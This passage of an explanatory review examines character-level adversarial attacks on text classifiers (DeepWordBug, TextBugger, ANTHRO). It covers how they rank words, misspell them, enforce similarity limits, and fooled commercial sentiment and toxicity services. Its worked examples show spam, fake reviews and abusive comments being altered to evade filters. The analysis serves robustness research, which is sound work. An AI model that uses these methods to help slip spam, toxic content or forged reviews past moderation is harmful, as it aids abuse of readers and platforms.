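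Pruthi and colleagues tested this on sentences from film reviews. They allowed one edit per sentence, never to the first or last letter of a word, and tried every possible edit until one changed the answer. One LSTM in the table looks words up in a list, and the other builds them from their letters. The figures are again accuracy in percent.

| Network | No attack | Swap | Deletion | Neighboring key | Insertion | Any of the four |
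|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | 79.2 | 64.3 | 63.7 | 60.2 | 60.0 | 58.6 |
| Character-based | 70.3 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 33.8 | 32.6 |

The kind of edit changes accuracy by about 4 points for the word-based network and about 20 points for the character-based one. Insertion, which offers by far the most options, does the most harm to the character-based network. These results strongly support the explanation. With a second edit, accuracy fell to 40.2% for the word-based network and 14.0% for the character-based one. Pruthi and colleagues found that a model that splits words into pieces is vulnerable for the same reason.

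These results seem to conflict with those of Gao and colleagues, whose character-based network held up better than their word-based one. The networks and texts differed, but the difference in attacks probably matters more. Against the character-based network, DeepWordBug only replaced letters with spaces. Pruthi and colleagues searched through all the options, which takes many more queries but fully exploits a network that responds differently to every spelling. The 44% average accuracy that DeepWordBug left the character-based network is therefore best read as the result of one simple attack. A more thorough search with the same limit on edits could probably have pushed it lower.

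## Why can text with few edits still be implausible?

An edit budget limits how many letters an attacker may change, but not how hard the result is to read. Gao and colleagues concede that a limit on edit distance "does not guarantee a cogent or coherent sentence meaning", and they rely instead on people's ability to understand text despite a few typos.

### What DeepWordBug checked

DeepWordBug enforces only an edit budget. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that readability is subjective but believe most readers should understand the altered texts well. They report no test with readers and no scores for similarity of meaning or fluency.

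Ebrahimi and colleagues ran a reader test for HotFlip, so such a test was feasible at the time, but their reassuring result doesn't apply to DeepWordBug. HotFlip changed an average of 4.18% of the characters to fool its classifier with at least 50% confidence, or about 8 characters in a 200-character news item. DeepWordBug's main experiments allowed up to 30 character changes. HotFlip also rejected any edit that produced another word in the vocabulary, a rule that DeepWordBug lacks.

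How much of a text 30 one-letter substitutions can damage depends on its length.

| Dataset | Average words per text | Share of words that 30 edits can misspell |
|---|---|---|
| AG's News | 40.6 | 74% |
| DBPedia | 54.5 | 55% |
| Amazon reviews (2 labels) | 82.6 | 36% |
| Yahoo! Answers | 85.2 | 35% |
| Yelp reviews (2 labels) | 129.5 | 23% |
| Enron email | 190.0 | 16% |

Average text length obscures how short many of the texts are. The median Yahoo text has only 57 words, so the edit budget covers more than half of the words in at least half of the Yahoo texts. Gao and colleagues write that the texts in every dataset are much longer than the number of words and characters they modified, which is fair for Enron but hard to accept for AG's News.

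Counting changed characters understates the damage. If an attacker changes one letter in every word of a text made up of five-letter words, only 20% of the letters are wrong, but every word is misspelled. Gao and colleagues also tried an edit budget of 5, with some success. That attack is much milder, changing about one word in eight of an average AG's News item.

The paper's examples show the same range. The spam email offering cheap refinancing is still readable despite the misspellings "nwes" and "thuosands". The legitimate email about a gas system is much harder to read. It begins "sujbect woulg yuo hvae" and goes on to "the east texma gsa ststem tp hte caethage curve". The edit distances of its 14 misspelled words add up to 21, well within a budget of 30.

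A patient reader can probably still work out most of what the email is asking, but may misread "texma". The original word was "texas", which is two edits away, while "texoma" is only one edit away and appears later in the same sentence. The sender is asking whether to map the East Texas gas system to the Carthage curve or the Texoma curve, so a reader who changes "texma" to "texoma" gets a detail of the question wrong.

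### Damage to the words that matter

Ordinary typos land more or less anywhere, often on words that a reader could do without. DeepWordBug edits the words that the classifier's answer depends on, and a reader often needs the same ones. In "this film has a special place in my heart", "heart" and "special" have the highest invented scores, and those two words express the compliment. The opinion is still clear if a reader can't make out "has" or "in", but not if both "special" and "heart" are illegible.

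Editing a short word also carries the risk of turning it into another word. Gao and colleagues consider such collisions very unlikely, but their estimate is for seven-letter strings. Replacing one letter of "not" can produce 75 different strings, and at least 15 of these are ordinary words: cot, dot, got, hot, jot, lot, pot, rot, tot, net, nit, nut, nod, nor and now. A random substitution therefore gives a real word at least one time in five.

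A collision can reverse the meaning of a text without leaving a visible typo. Suppose a classifier labels "this film is not good" as negative, and the attack changes the sentence to "this film is now good". If the classifier switches to positive, it is right, but the experiment compares the new answer with the label of the original text, so it would still count the attack as successful. A sentiment classifier is also likely to depend on the word "not", which makes it a natural target.

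Most collisions are less harmful. "This film is nut good" looks like a mistake that a reader would correct from context. Short words also rarely decide the topic of a news story. The problem should be greatest in sentiment analysis, where a single "not" can decide the label. Gao and colleagues give only their seven-letter estimate, but a count of actual collisions would have settled the question.

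### What people can read

Gao and colleagues cite one figure for how well people cope with jumbled letters, a slowdown of about 11% in reading speed. It comes from a short paper by Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*. They ran their study because a widely shared internet hoax had claimed that researchers at Cambridge University found jumbled words easy to read, when no such study existed.

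Thirty students at Durham University read 80 sentences while a device tracked their eye movements. In the altered sentences, two neighboring letters were swapped in every content word longer than four letters, or about 40% of all words. The position of the swap within the word made a large difference.

| Position of the swap | Examples | Words per minute | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No swap | could, solve, problem | 255 | |
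| Inside the word | cuold, slove, probelm | 227 | 11% |
| End of the word | coudl, sloev, problme | 189 | 26% |
| Beginning of the word | oculd, oslve, rpoblem | 163 | 36% |

The 11% figure therefore appears to cover only the mildest kind of jumbling, which stays inside the word. (Rayner and colleagues give it as 12%, but a fall from 255 to 227 is 11%.) DeepWordBug can also move the first or last letter. A five-letter word has four pairs of neighboring letters, and two of them include the first or last letter. If the attack picks a pair at random, half of its swaps in five-letter words, and all of its swaps in three-letter words, will be of the kinds that slow readers more. Of the 14 misspelled words in the gas email, ten have a wrong first or last letter.

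A more serious mismatch is that the study measured swaps, whereas DeepWordBug's main results on the word-based network come from substitutions. Rayner and colleagues summarize a 1975 experiment by Rayner and Kaiser that tested substitutions. Replacing letters inside a word with similar-looking ones, as in "pncblem", doubled sentence reading time. Dissimilar letters tripled it when they were inside the word, as in "prkylem", and quadrupled it when they were at the beginning, as in "fyoblem". Comprehension also suffered, except with similar-looking letters inside the word.

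Most of those examples have two wrong letters per word, and DeepWordBug usually changes only one, so its misspellings should slow readers less. Still, the comparison is evidence against edit distance as a measure of readability. "Probelm" and "prkylem" are both at a distance of 2 from "problem", but readers took about 12% longer over sentences with the first kind of change and three times as long over sentences with the second. The two figures come from separate experiments, but differences in method are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

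The Durham students answered comprehension questions with high accuracy, so the sentences had mostly kept their meaning, which supports Gao and colleagues. But half of the students said there were a few words they hadn't understood, even though every short word was intact, such as "not" in the sample sentence "The boy cuold not slove the probelm". Rayner and colleagues expected the text to be harder to read if every word were jumbled, and the edit limit for an average AG's News item allows misspellings in nearly twice the share of words that they tested.

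Xiong, Qiao and Legge (2019), in *Reading with letter transpositions in central and peripheral vision*, found the same order of difficulty with a different method. Eighteen people read aloud sentences that were flashed one word at a time. When they looked straight at the words, swapping letters at the beginning of words cut reading speed by 48%, at the end by 38% and inside by 30%. The losses were probably larger here partly because readers couldn't go back to a puzzling word.

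Because their subjects read aloud, Xiong and colleagues could tell that people misread the unaltered words more often too. With swaps at the beginning of the longer words, accuracy on the unaltered words fell by about 15 percentage points. A misspelling can thus make the words around it harder to read, so the share of misspelled words understates the harm to the sentence.

Xiong and colleagues discarded any sentence in which a swap had produced a different word, such as "diary" for "dairy". This was sensible for a study of letter order, but the results therefore don't apply to cases like "now" for "not".

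### Typos that typists don't make

A text can be readable and still look wrong. People are used to typos, but real typos follow patterns that a random letter usually doesn't fit. Grudin (1983), in *Error Patterns in Novice and Skilled Transcription Typing*, analyzed a table of 60,000 typing errors from 1928 in which one letter had replaced another. In 43% of them, the typist had hit the key immediately left or right of the correct one, and in another 15%, the neighboring key in the same column. If every letter were equally likely to replace every other, those two groups would make up only about 12% of substitutions.

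The gas email has both plausible and implausible misspellings. "Tp" for "to" is an easy slip because O and P are neighbors on the keyboard. "Bs" for "as" and "che" for "the" are much harder to explain as slips. Swaps such as "hte" look natural and are the changes people read through most easily. Yet under plain edit distance, a swap counts as two edits and a random letter as one, so an attacker who wants to keep the edit count low has a reason to choose the stranger-looking misspelling.

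The number of typos can also give the attack away. Grudin reports error rates between 0.4% and 1.9% for six professional typists who had been told to type for speed, and 3.2% for high school beginners. A news item with three misspelled words out of every four is far outside that range. (Whether the particular misspellings that attacks generate ever occur in real writing is a separate question, and researchers have since tested it.)

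### Four kinds of constraint

Readability, grammar and naturalness can fail separately, so it helps to name each requirement. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) proposed four kinds of constraint. Jack Lanchantin and Yanjun Qi, who co-wrote the paper, had also worked on DeepWordBug.

Morris and colleagues define an attack as successful if it reaches its goal, such as any wrong label, and the altered text passes every constraint the attacker has chosen. They write the goal as a yes-or-no function G(F, x′) and each constraint as a yes-or-no function Cᵢ(x, x′) of the original and altered text. DeepWordBug has a single constraint, d(x, x′) ≤ ε. Morris and colleagues illustrate the four kinds of constraint with changes to Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

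| Constraint | What it requires | A change that violates it | DeepWordBug's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantics | The meaning stays the same | "winter's day" for "summer's day" | None |
| Grammaticality | The change adds no errors of grammar | "Shall I compares thee" | None |
| Overlap | The two texts share most of their characters | "conpp$haaare" for "compare" | Edit distance |
| Non-suspicion | The text appears unmodified | "Am I gonna compare thee" | None |

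The last example is readable and keeps the meaning, but "gonna" is out of place in a sonnet. Whether a text raises suspicion depends on where it appears. Morris and colleagues point out that a sentence that would seem normal in a kindergartner's homework might stand out in an academic paper.

Overlap differs from the other three because readers have no direct interest in it. Changing "film" to "picture" replaces most of the word's letters, but the sentence still means the same and reads well, so plausible text doesn't require a small edit distance. A small edit distance isn't enough for plausibility either, and edit distance doesn't measure how similar two texts look. Replacing a Latin "a" with an "x" is one edit, and so is replacing it with the Cyrillic letter of the same shape, which no reader will see.

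Morris and colleagues list DeepWordBug and HotFlip among the attacks that are supposed to satisfy every kind of constraint except grammaticality. But they add that misspellings preserve the meaning only if readers can correct them, and may avoid suspicion if there are few. The refinancing email, with its two swaps, meets both conditions. The gas email stays within the limit on edit distance, but it would make almost any reader suspicious, and "texma" makes its meaning somewhat uncertain.

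Later papers make a similar distinction. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) divides attacks on text into those meant to make changes readers won't see and those meant to preserve the meaning. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) lists DeepWordBug among early attacks with only visual constraints, in contrast to more recent ones that try to measure the change in meaning.

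### Does the text have to be plausible?

Gao and colleagues anticipate the objection that readers can see their changes. They reply, first, that the altered texts meet the formal definition of an adversarial example. This doesn't settle much, because the definition limits the size of the change instead of requiring that the correct label stay the same, and the dispute is about whether limiting the size is enough to preserve the label.

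Their second reply is better. If a person understands the altered text to mean the same as the original, the correct label is also the same, and a classifier that changes its answer is wrong whether or not anyone notices the typo. This is a good defense of visible edits. It doesn't take a reader study to show that "nwes" means "news", or that a filter has a weakness if it misclassifies a text because of that typo. But the argument assumes that the meaning survives, which needs testing when a 41-word text has 30 misspellings. The argument is also hard to reconcile with other passages of the paper, which describe the changes as "imperceivable".

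The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) takes a stricter view. It argues that people and grammar-checking software easily spot invalid words, so texts containing them are a poor way to attack a real system and are acceptable only for making models more robust. This argument is fair about software but too strong about people, because spammers were misspelling words to get past filters long before DeepWordBug, even though their readers could easily see the misspellings.

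A better approach is to ask what the attacker wants, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) do in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They wrote mainly about defenses for image classifiers, most of which assumed an attacker who makes tiny changes to a given picture. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need undetectable changes and found no compelling case. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past the software that recognizes the broadcast, but the viewers want to watch the match and will put up with obvious cropping.

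Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they are allowed to submit. Some must start from a given input and make changes that are undetectable or at least preserve its content. Others can create an input from scratch, as long as it looks genuine to a person or contains something specific, such as an advertisement. The least constrained can submit anything. How realistic the text has to be therefore depends on the type of attacker.

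In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) made the same criticism of research on text. They complain that most papers mix up several uses of adversarial examples, such as security, evaluating models and producing training data, and they want security research to start from the goals of real attackers. The DeepWordBug paper is a good example of this confusion. Its defense of visible typos works for evaluation, where exposing an error is enough. But its title presents the attack as a way to "evade" classifiers, and whether it can do that depends on who is using it and who will read the result.

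The spammer who sends the refinancing email needs the filter to let it through and the recipient to understand the offer. The two swaps got it past the filter and left the offer legible, so the attack works by either standard. Some recipients will notice the typos and delete the message, but a bulk mailer doesn't need every recipient to respond. Gilmer and colleagues mention an earlier spam filter that Sculley, Wachman and Brodley built specifically to withstand deliberate misspellings because real spammers were using them.

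A limit of 30 edits matters little to a spammer, who can rewrite the whole message or put the advertisement in an image. The spammer may not need to edit at all. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the classifier makes a mistake. The word-based network misclassified 3.6% of the unaltered Enron emails, so a spammer who sends enough different messages can expect a few to get through.

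The gas email is readable, but it makes little sense as an attack. It was a legitimate message, and the misspellings got it labeled as spam. The person in a position to misspell it is the sender, who presumably wanted it to arrive. The example is still of some interest as an evaluation of the filter. Phishing has a different problem, because a message that claims to come from a bank has to look as if a bank wrote it, and many people have learned to treat bad spelling as a warning sign.

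Suppose a restaurant owner pays someone to post a glowing review on a site that uses a classifier to remove fakes. If misspellings get the review past the classifier and readers still understand it, the attack passes the test that Gao and colleagues propose. But the review may still be useless to the owner, because it has to persuade people that a satisfied customer wrote it. In Morris and colleagues' terms, this attacker needs non-suspicion as well as semantics.

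An average Yelp review in the two-label dataset has about 130 words, so 30 edits would misspell nearly one in four. Few diners make that many typos. The attack would also concentrate on the words that the classifier relies on most, and if those include "delicious" and "friendly", it would garble the words meant to persuade readers. Real customers do make two or three typos, though, and a "hte" might even help the review look genuine. For someone forging reviews, the results that Gao and colleagues obtained with a budget of 5 edits are therefore more relevant than the headline results with 30, although a forger would do better to choose the typos by hand than to use letters picked at random.

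## How did TextBugger add a check on meaning?

After every change, TextBugger uses a neural network to compare the meaning of the altered text with that of the original, and it returns nothing if the two differ too much. In *TEXTBUGGER*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) describe a white-box version, which ranks words by gradient, and a black-box version, which needs only the classifier's scores. They presented the attack at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2019.

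DeepWordBug limited the number of edits with the condition d(x, x′) ≤ ε. TextBugger instead requires a minimum similarity score, S(x, x′) ≥ 0.8, and doesn't limit the number of edits.

### Finding the words

The black-box version first submits each sentence to the classifier on its own, discards any that get a different label from the full text, and sorts the rest by the classifier's confidence in the original label. Li and colleagues reason that most sentences in a review describe facts and only a few express the reviewer's opinion.

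The attack then takes the top sentence and scores each word by deleting it:

score of wⱼ = P(w₁ … wₘ) − P(w₁ … wⱼ₋₁ wⱼ₊₁ … wₘ)

This is DeepWordBug's Replace-1 score, except that TextBugger removes the word instead of replacing it. Ranking sentences first reduces the number of queries. A 216-word review might have 12 sentences of 18 words each. Ranking the sentences takes 12 queries and ranking the words of the top-ranked sentence takes about 18 more, compared with 216 for ranking every word. If changing one sentence isn't enough to change the label, the attack moves on to the next and needs more queries.

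### Five ways to change a word

For each word on the list, TextBugger generates five kinds of change, which Li and colleagues call bugs. The last column gives invented probabilities for the earlier example, "this film has a special place in my heart", which a word-based classifier labels positive with probability 0.95.

| Change | Restriction | "heart" becomes | P(positive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a space | Only in words of fewer than six letters | he art | 0.57 |
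| Delete a letter | Never the first or last | hert | 0.62 |
| Swap two neighboring letters | Never the first or last, and only in words of more than four letters | haert | 0.62 |
| Substitute a character | A look-alike, such as "0" for "o", or a neighboring key | he@rt | 0.62 |
| Substitute a word | One of the five nearest words in a set of word vectors | soul | 0.90 |

TextBugger tries each candidate in the text and keeps the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most, which here is "he art". The three misspellings in the middle have the same effect because the classifier maps them all to the unknown token.

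Several of these restrictions help readers. TextBugger swaps letters only inside a word, where swaps slow reading least, and it substitutes letters from neighboring keys, which look more like real typos than DeepWordBug's random letters do. The limit on inserted spaces exists because a long word might split into two real ones, although a short word can too, as in "he art". Two of Li and colleagues' own examples, "f oolish" and "clich es", break the limit because both come from seven-letter words.

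The fifth change makes TextBugger a partly word-level attack and carries the greatest risk to meaning. Li and colleagues noticed that some sets of word vectors place "worst" close to "better", so replacing a word with its neighbor would reverse a review. They used GloVe vectors instead and describe neighbors in that set as guaranteed to be similar in meaning. That claim is too strong, because GloVe vectors are also based on which words appear near each other, and opposites often appear near the same words.

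### Measuring similarity

To compare two texts, TextBugger uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network that turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Its developers trained it on several language tasks so that texts with similar meanings would get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two vectors p and q is the cosine of the angle between them:

S(p, q) = Σᵢ pᵢqᵢ / (√(Σᵢ pᵢ²) · √(Σᵢ qᵢ²))

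The top of the fraction multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, so only their directions affect the result. For p = (1, 2, 2) and q = (2, 2, 1), the top is 2 + 4 + 2 = 8, both lengths are 3, and the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

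Li and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.8 to balance the quality of the altered text against the strength of the attack. Readers can't interpret this number by itself, and other researchers have tested how well such scores match human judgment.

In the paper, TextBugger changed more words in longer documents, but the similarity score did not fall because the changed words were still a small share of the text. This is a weakness, since a single change that reverses the opinion in a 200-word review may also hardly affect the score.

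### A loop that knows when to stop

DeepWordBug edits until it has spent its budget. TextBugger's loop, slightly simplified, instead checks two things after each change:

```
for each sentence, most important first:
    rank its words by the effect of deleting them
    for each word, highest score first:
        put the most damaging of the five changes into x'
        if similarity(x, x') <= 0.8:  return nothing
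        if the label of x' is wrong:  return x'
return nothing
```

In the example, "he art" lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.57, so the label holds and the loop continues. The next word is "special", which is too long for an inserted space. Suppose that "speical" brings the probability down to 0.33 and that the similarity is still 0.86. The label is now negative, and the attack returns

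this film has a speical place in my he art

With a budget of 5, DeepWordBug went on to misspell "place", "my" and "film" as well.

If a change lowers the similarity score too far, TextBugger stops without trying a milder change to the same word. For example, if "speical" had lowered the score to 0.79, TextBugger would have returned nothing, even though the label had changed.

### Results on the services of 2018

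Li and colleagues attacked commercial services whose inner workings they could not see. The table gives some of their results in percent. The first four rows cover sentiment in IMDB film reviews, and the last two cover toxic comments from Wikipedia. DeepWordBug always changed 10% of the words.

| Service | Accuracy before attack | DeepWordBug success | TextBugger success | Words TextBugger changed |
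|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 75.3 | 68.1 | 100 | 1.2 |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6 | 56.3 | 100 | 5.7 |
| IBM Watson | 89.6 | 34.5 | 97.1 | 8.6 |
| Google Cloud | 85.3 | 43.6 | 70.1 | 1.9 |
| Google Perspective | 98.7 | 33.5 | 60.1 | 5.6 |
| Aylien | 74.5 | 53.1 | 68.4 | 32.0 |

In the test on Amazon's service, the reviews averaged 216 words. TextBugger needed to change only two or three words per review, while DeepWordBug changed about 22 and failed a third of the time. In one review, TextBugger split "weak" into "wea k" and put look-alike characters into "Unfortunately" and "terrible". Amazon's service went from 100% confident that the review was negative to 89% confident that it was positive.

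Amazon's service was also easy to fool, as it misclassified a quarter of the reviews even before they were altered. The attack failed in about 40% of cases against Perspective, which had been nearly always right beforehand. TextBugger had to change almost a third of the words to fool Aylien's toxicity detector, which shows how much damage to a text a minimum similarity requirement can allow. Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies, which promised to fix them, so these figures apply only to the services as they were then.

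The comparison with DeepWordBug provides little evidence about the value of checking meaning. A similarity check can only reject texts, so it cannot raise the success rate. TextBugger's advantage must come from its search, which tries several changes per word and keeps the one that harms the classifier most, whereas the DeepWordBug in this experiment picked a change at random. The 10% figure for DeepWordBug is the share of words it was set to change, not the share it needed to change.

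Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) provide a fairer comparison in *TCAB*, a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks on classifiers based on the language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They used TextAttack's version of DeepWordBug, which searches among several misspellings, as TextBugger does. This version has no meaning check, and it succeeded more often than TextAttack's TextBugger on all six datasets, for example 74% against 57% on IMDB reviews.

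### What readers made of the altered texts

Unlike Gao and colleagues, Li and colleagues also tested their texts on people. They took 500 original and 500 altered texts from the film reviews and the toxic comments. Every altered text had fooled its classifier, and half of them came from the white-box version of the attack. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labeled each text as positive or negative, or as toxic or non-toxic, and marked any words that looked suspicious or inappropriate. They collected 3,177 valid annotations from 297 workers, none of whom saw more than 20 texts.

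The workers gave 95.5% of the original texts and 94.9% of the altered texts their original label. In both groups, nearly all the mistakes were on a few ambiguous texts. This is good evidence that the changes preserved readers' overall judgment of the texts, and the comparison with the unaltered texts makes it much more convincing than the 94.9% figure alone.

However, a label is a coarse measure of meaning. A long review usually expresses its opinion several times, so a reader can miss a word or two and still choose correctly between positive and negative. The workers did not have to say what the review praised or criticized. A test like this would not have detected the confusion between "texas" and "texoma" in the gas email.

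The results on suspicion are harder to interpret. The workers found 30.1% of the errors that TextBugger had added and 38.0% of the errors that were already there, so the added errors were no easier to spot than ordinary ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the changes are inconspicuous, but a reader needs to notice only one to become suspicious. If a reader has a 30.1% chance of spotting each added error, independently of the others, the chance of spotting at least one is 66% for three errors, as in the Amazon review above, and 88% for six, as in another of the paper's examples.

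How easily workers found a change also depended on its kind. They found inserted spaces most easily, followed by character substitutions, although they seldom noticed a "1" in place of an "l". Replaced words were the hardest to find and are also the hardest for a spelling corrector to undo. Inserted spaces were also the most effective and most common change against Amazon and Azure, the two services on which TextBugger never failed with IMDB reviews.

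Readers can notice an error without suspecting an attack. In an angry comment, "shti" looks like a hasty typo, while "fo0lish" looks more like an attempt to get past a filter. Li and colleagues did not ask whether a person had written the text or whether someone had tampered with it. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) later asked readers a similar question, with TextBugger as one of the attacks.

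### Two later checks

Asthana and colleagues got a much worse result when they asked readers about the attacks in their collection. Five workers rated each text from 1 to 5, and the label counted as preserved only if the median rating was on the correct side of 3. TextAttack's version of TextBugger preserved the label in 89% of the toxic Wikipedia comments, but in only 67% of short film-review excerpts and 56% of IMDB reviews. OpenAttack's version did worse on the film reviews, preserving the label in 50% of the excerpts and 46% of the IMDB reviews.

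Part of the gap from 94.9% comes from the scoring, since a median of exactly 3 counts as a failure here, while Li and colleagues' workers had no neutral option. There were also no unaltered texts for comparison, so nobody knows how many of the originals would have passed. The IMDB figure is based on at most 45 reviews.

These reservations apply equally to DeepWordBug, so comparing the two attacks is more informative than either figure alone. Averaged over the six datasets, 73.5% of DeepWordBug's texts kept their label, compared with 71.7% of TextBugger's. On this evidence, the similarity check did not measurably help texts keep their label.

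An example from Asthana and colleagues suggests how a bad change can get past TextBugger's checks. TextBugger deleted a letter from "moron" in an abusive comment, and the classifier labeled the result, "YOu moon, do not accuse me", as non-toxic. The deletion produced a real word, and neither the similarity threshold nor any other rule prevented it. Most readers would probably still recognize the insult from the rest of the comment.

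Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) report more favorable results in *Adversarial GLUE*. They ran a range of attacks to build a difficult test for language models, and they call TextBugger "the most effective and valid attack method" of those they compared. (Bo Li co-wrote both this paper and *TextBugger*.) Five annotators agreed on the sentiment of TextBugger's unfiltered texts with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For the other attacks, most of which replace words or rephrase sentences, kappa was between 0.12 and 0.29. A reader can mentally correct a typo but can't recover the original word from a badly chosen synonym.

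Even so, Wang and colleagues discarded 87% to 93% of TextBugger's texts, depending on the task. Across all the attacks, most of the discarded texts had failed to fool two further models or had more than 15% of their words changed, so these percentages don't show how many of TextBugger's texts had lost their meaning.

### The 59 percent figure

*ReinforceBug* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2021), which presents a rival attack, gives the harshest assessment of TextBugger. Sabir and colleagues write that TextBugger changes more than 59% of the words on average, with low similarity and many language errors, and that its success rate is therefore an overestimate. Li and colleagues had reported changing between 1.2% and 10.2% of the words in film reviews. The table shows Sabir and colleagues' measurements, which are percentages except for average length and similarity.

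| Dataset | Average words | Words changed | Similarity | Spelling errors in originals | Spelling errors after attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email | 244 | 46.6 | 0.62 | 3.1 | 13.4 | 43.1 |
| Twitter spam | 15 | 24.7 | 0.59 | 10.7 | 25.8 | 66.0 |
| Yelp reviews | 139 | 21.9 | 0.67 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 44.9 |
| Toxic comments | 70 | 24.8 | 0.61 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 42.1 |

The four shares of changed words average 29.5%, and none reaches the published figure of 59%. That figure is exactly twice the average, so somebody probably divided the total by two instead of four. A second set of results, on texts held back for testing, averages 30.5%. Sabir and colleagues did not correct the sentence in the NAACL conference version.

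That still leaves a large gap, and the similarity scores account for much of it. As Li and colleagues describe it, TextBugger returns nothing once the similarity falls to 0.8, so its successful texts cannot average 0.62. Sabir and colleagues don't give their TextBugger settings, but they must have used a lower threshold or none, unless they computed similarity differently. They required 0.60 for their own attack, but the Twitter average is below even that.

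The threshold stops the attack after a certain amount of damage to the text, even if the label hasn't changed. Removing it directly raises the number of changed words, because the loop then continues until the label changes and the heavily damaged result counts as a success. In the average Enron email, 46.6% of the words is about 114 words.

The target models also differed. Sabir and colleagues trained their own recurrent networks, which classified about 98% of the Enron emails and 94% of the tweets correctly before the attack, and a more accurate classifier may take more changes to fool. Text length also distorts the percentages. One changed word is about 7% of a 15-word tweet, so 24.7% means fewer than four words.

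The software may also matter, because "TextBugger" now refers to several programs. TextAttack's version keeps the threshold of 0.8 but ranks all the words without first ranking sentences. It skips very common words and inserts spaces into words of any length, so it could turn "careless" into "care less". Researchers often use this version as a standard test. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), for example, uses it with the default settings.

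The increase in misspellings is believable, since TextBugger mostly misspells words. The grammar figures are doubtful. Sabir and colleagues report grammar errors of 35.7% for TextBugger's Enron emails and 9.9% for their own attack's, but 31% for the unaltered emails. Their attack is unlikely to have corrected two thirds of the mistakes in the originals, so the figures are probably not comparable.

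ReinforceBug's best criticism of TextBugger is that it alters links. TextBugger changed 35% of the web addresses in the Enron emails and 98% of those in the tweets. A phishing message with a broken link is useless to its sender. ReinforceBug never edits a web address, and in emails it also leaves names and email addresses alone. The original TextBugger has no such rule, and adjusting its similarity threshold can't make up for this because a sentence encoder can't test whether a link still works.

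## Can an attack use only misspellings that people write?

Yes, though the best-known results for such an attack come from a version that also invents misspellings. *Perturbations in the Wild* introduced the attack, ANTHRO, in 2022. ANTHRO looks up each word in a collection of misspellings that people have written, whereas DeepWordBug and TextBugger generate misspellings from hand-written rules.

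### Finding misspellings by sound

The collection comes from more than 18 million sentences containing over 600,000 variant spellings. Nobody had labeled "dirrty" as a form of "dirty", so the method has to identify which strings are spellings of the same word. It relies on people usually keeping a word's sound when they respell it on purpose.

The starting point is Soundex, a code patented in 1918 for filing surnames by sound. Soundex keeps the first letter of a word, drops the vowels, and turns the other consonants into digits. Consonants that sound alike share a digit: c, k and s become 2, d and t become 3, m and n become 5, and r becomes 6. Neighboring letters with the same digit count once. The code stops after three digits, and zeros fill any missing places.

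| String | Soundex code | Edits from the intended word |
|---|---|---|
| democrats | D526 | 0 |
| demokRATs | D526 | 1, ignoring capitals |
| dirty | D630 | 0 |
| dirrty | D630 | 1 |
| ditry | D360 | 2 |

Plain Soundex gives unrelated words such as "dirty", "dart" and "dread" the same code, and it can't match "5tupid" with "stupid" because the first character is a digit. ANTHRO's extended code also takes account of the leading characters and of characters that look alike, according to *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023), which shares two authors with the ANTHRO paper. The method then discards any string more than d edits from the original word, where the attacker sets d.

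Suppose a classifier labels "the democrats are dirty" as toxic with probability 0.80, and d is 1, ignoring capitals. These probabilities are invented. ANTHRO starts with the word that most affects the classifier's output, say "dirty", and tries each stored variant. If "dirtyy" lowers the probability to 0.66 and "dirrty" lowers it to 0.58, the attack keeps "dirrty". The label is still "toxic", so it moves on to "democrats". With "demokRATs" the probability falls to 0.44, and the attack returns "the demokRATs are dirrty".

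The sound code also excludes many mistakes that people make. "Ditry" is a common typing error, but swapping the "r" and the "t" changes the code, so ANTHRO would not offer it for "dirty" however often people had typed it. In the earlier example about the film, "herat" has the same code as "heart", but "hexrt" does not. ANTHRO's collection therefore consists mainly of spellings that still sound right, so it covers deliberate respellings better than typing errors.

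### Do people write what the attacks generate?

*Perturbations in the Wild* tested whether four other attacks produce realistic misspellings by searching real comments for the attacks' misspellings of offensive words. One of the four, VIPER, replaces letters with accented or otherwise similar-looking characters. The table gives the percentage of each attack's misspellings that appeared in the comments.

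| Attack | Reddit comments | News comments |
|---|---|---|
| ANTHRO | 82.4 | 55.7 |
| TextBugger | 51.6 | 7.1 |
| VIPER | 3.2 | 0.13 |
| DeepWordBug | 0 | 0.27 |

ANTHRO was bound to score well because all its misspellings come from text people wrote. It falls short of 100% only because a spelling collected in one place may not occur in another. TextBugger's result is more informative. On the Reddit test, about half of its misspellings were ones people had written, which is respectable for a few rules for deleting, swapping and substituting letters.

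The two columns are hard to compare because the news test probably covered many more words than the Reddit test. On Reddit, DeepWordBug had only 31 variants of five words, so a single match would be 3.2%. The news test's figure of 0.27% requires at least several hundred variants. TextBugger's drop from 51.6% to 7.1% may therefore reflect the choice of words as much as any difference between Reddit users and newspaper readers. VIPER's 3.2% on Reddit equals one match in 31, so it may come from a single misspelling.

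Finding a string in a comment also doesn't show which word the writer meant. A search for "heat" as a misspelling of "heart" would find thousands of examples, but nearly all the writers would have meant "heat", as in hot weather or the Miami Heat basketball team.

### Which DeepWordBug scored zero?

The 0% for DeepWordBug measures a different kind of edit from the ones in the 2018 paper. *Perturbations in the Wild* describes DeepWordBug as an attack that uses homoglyphs, but none of the four edits that Gao and colleagues define there uses them.

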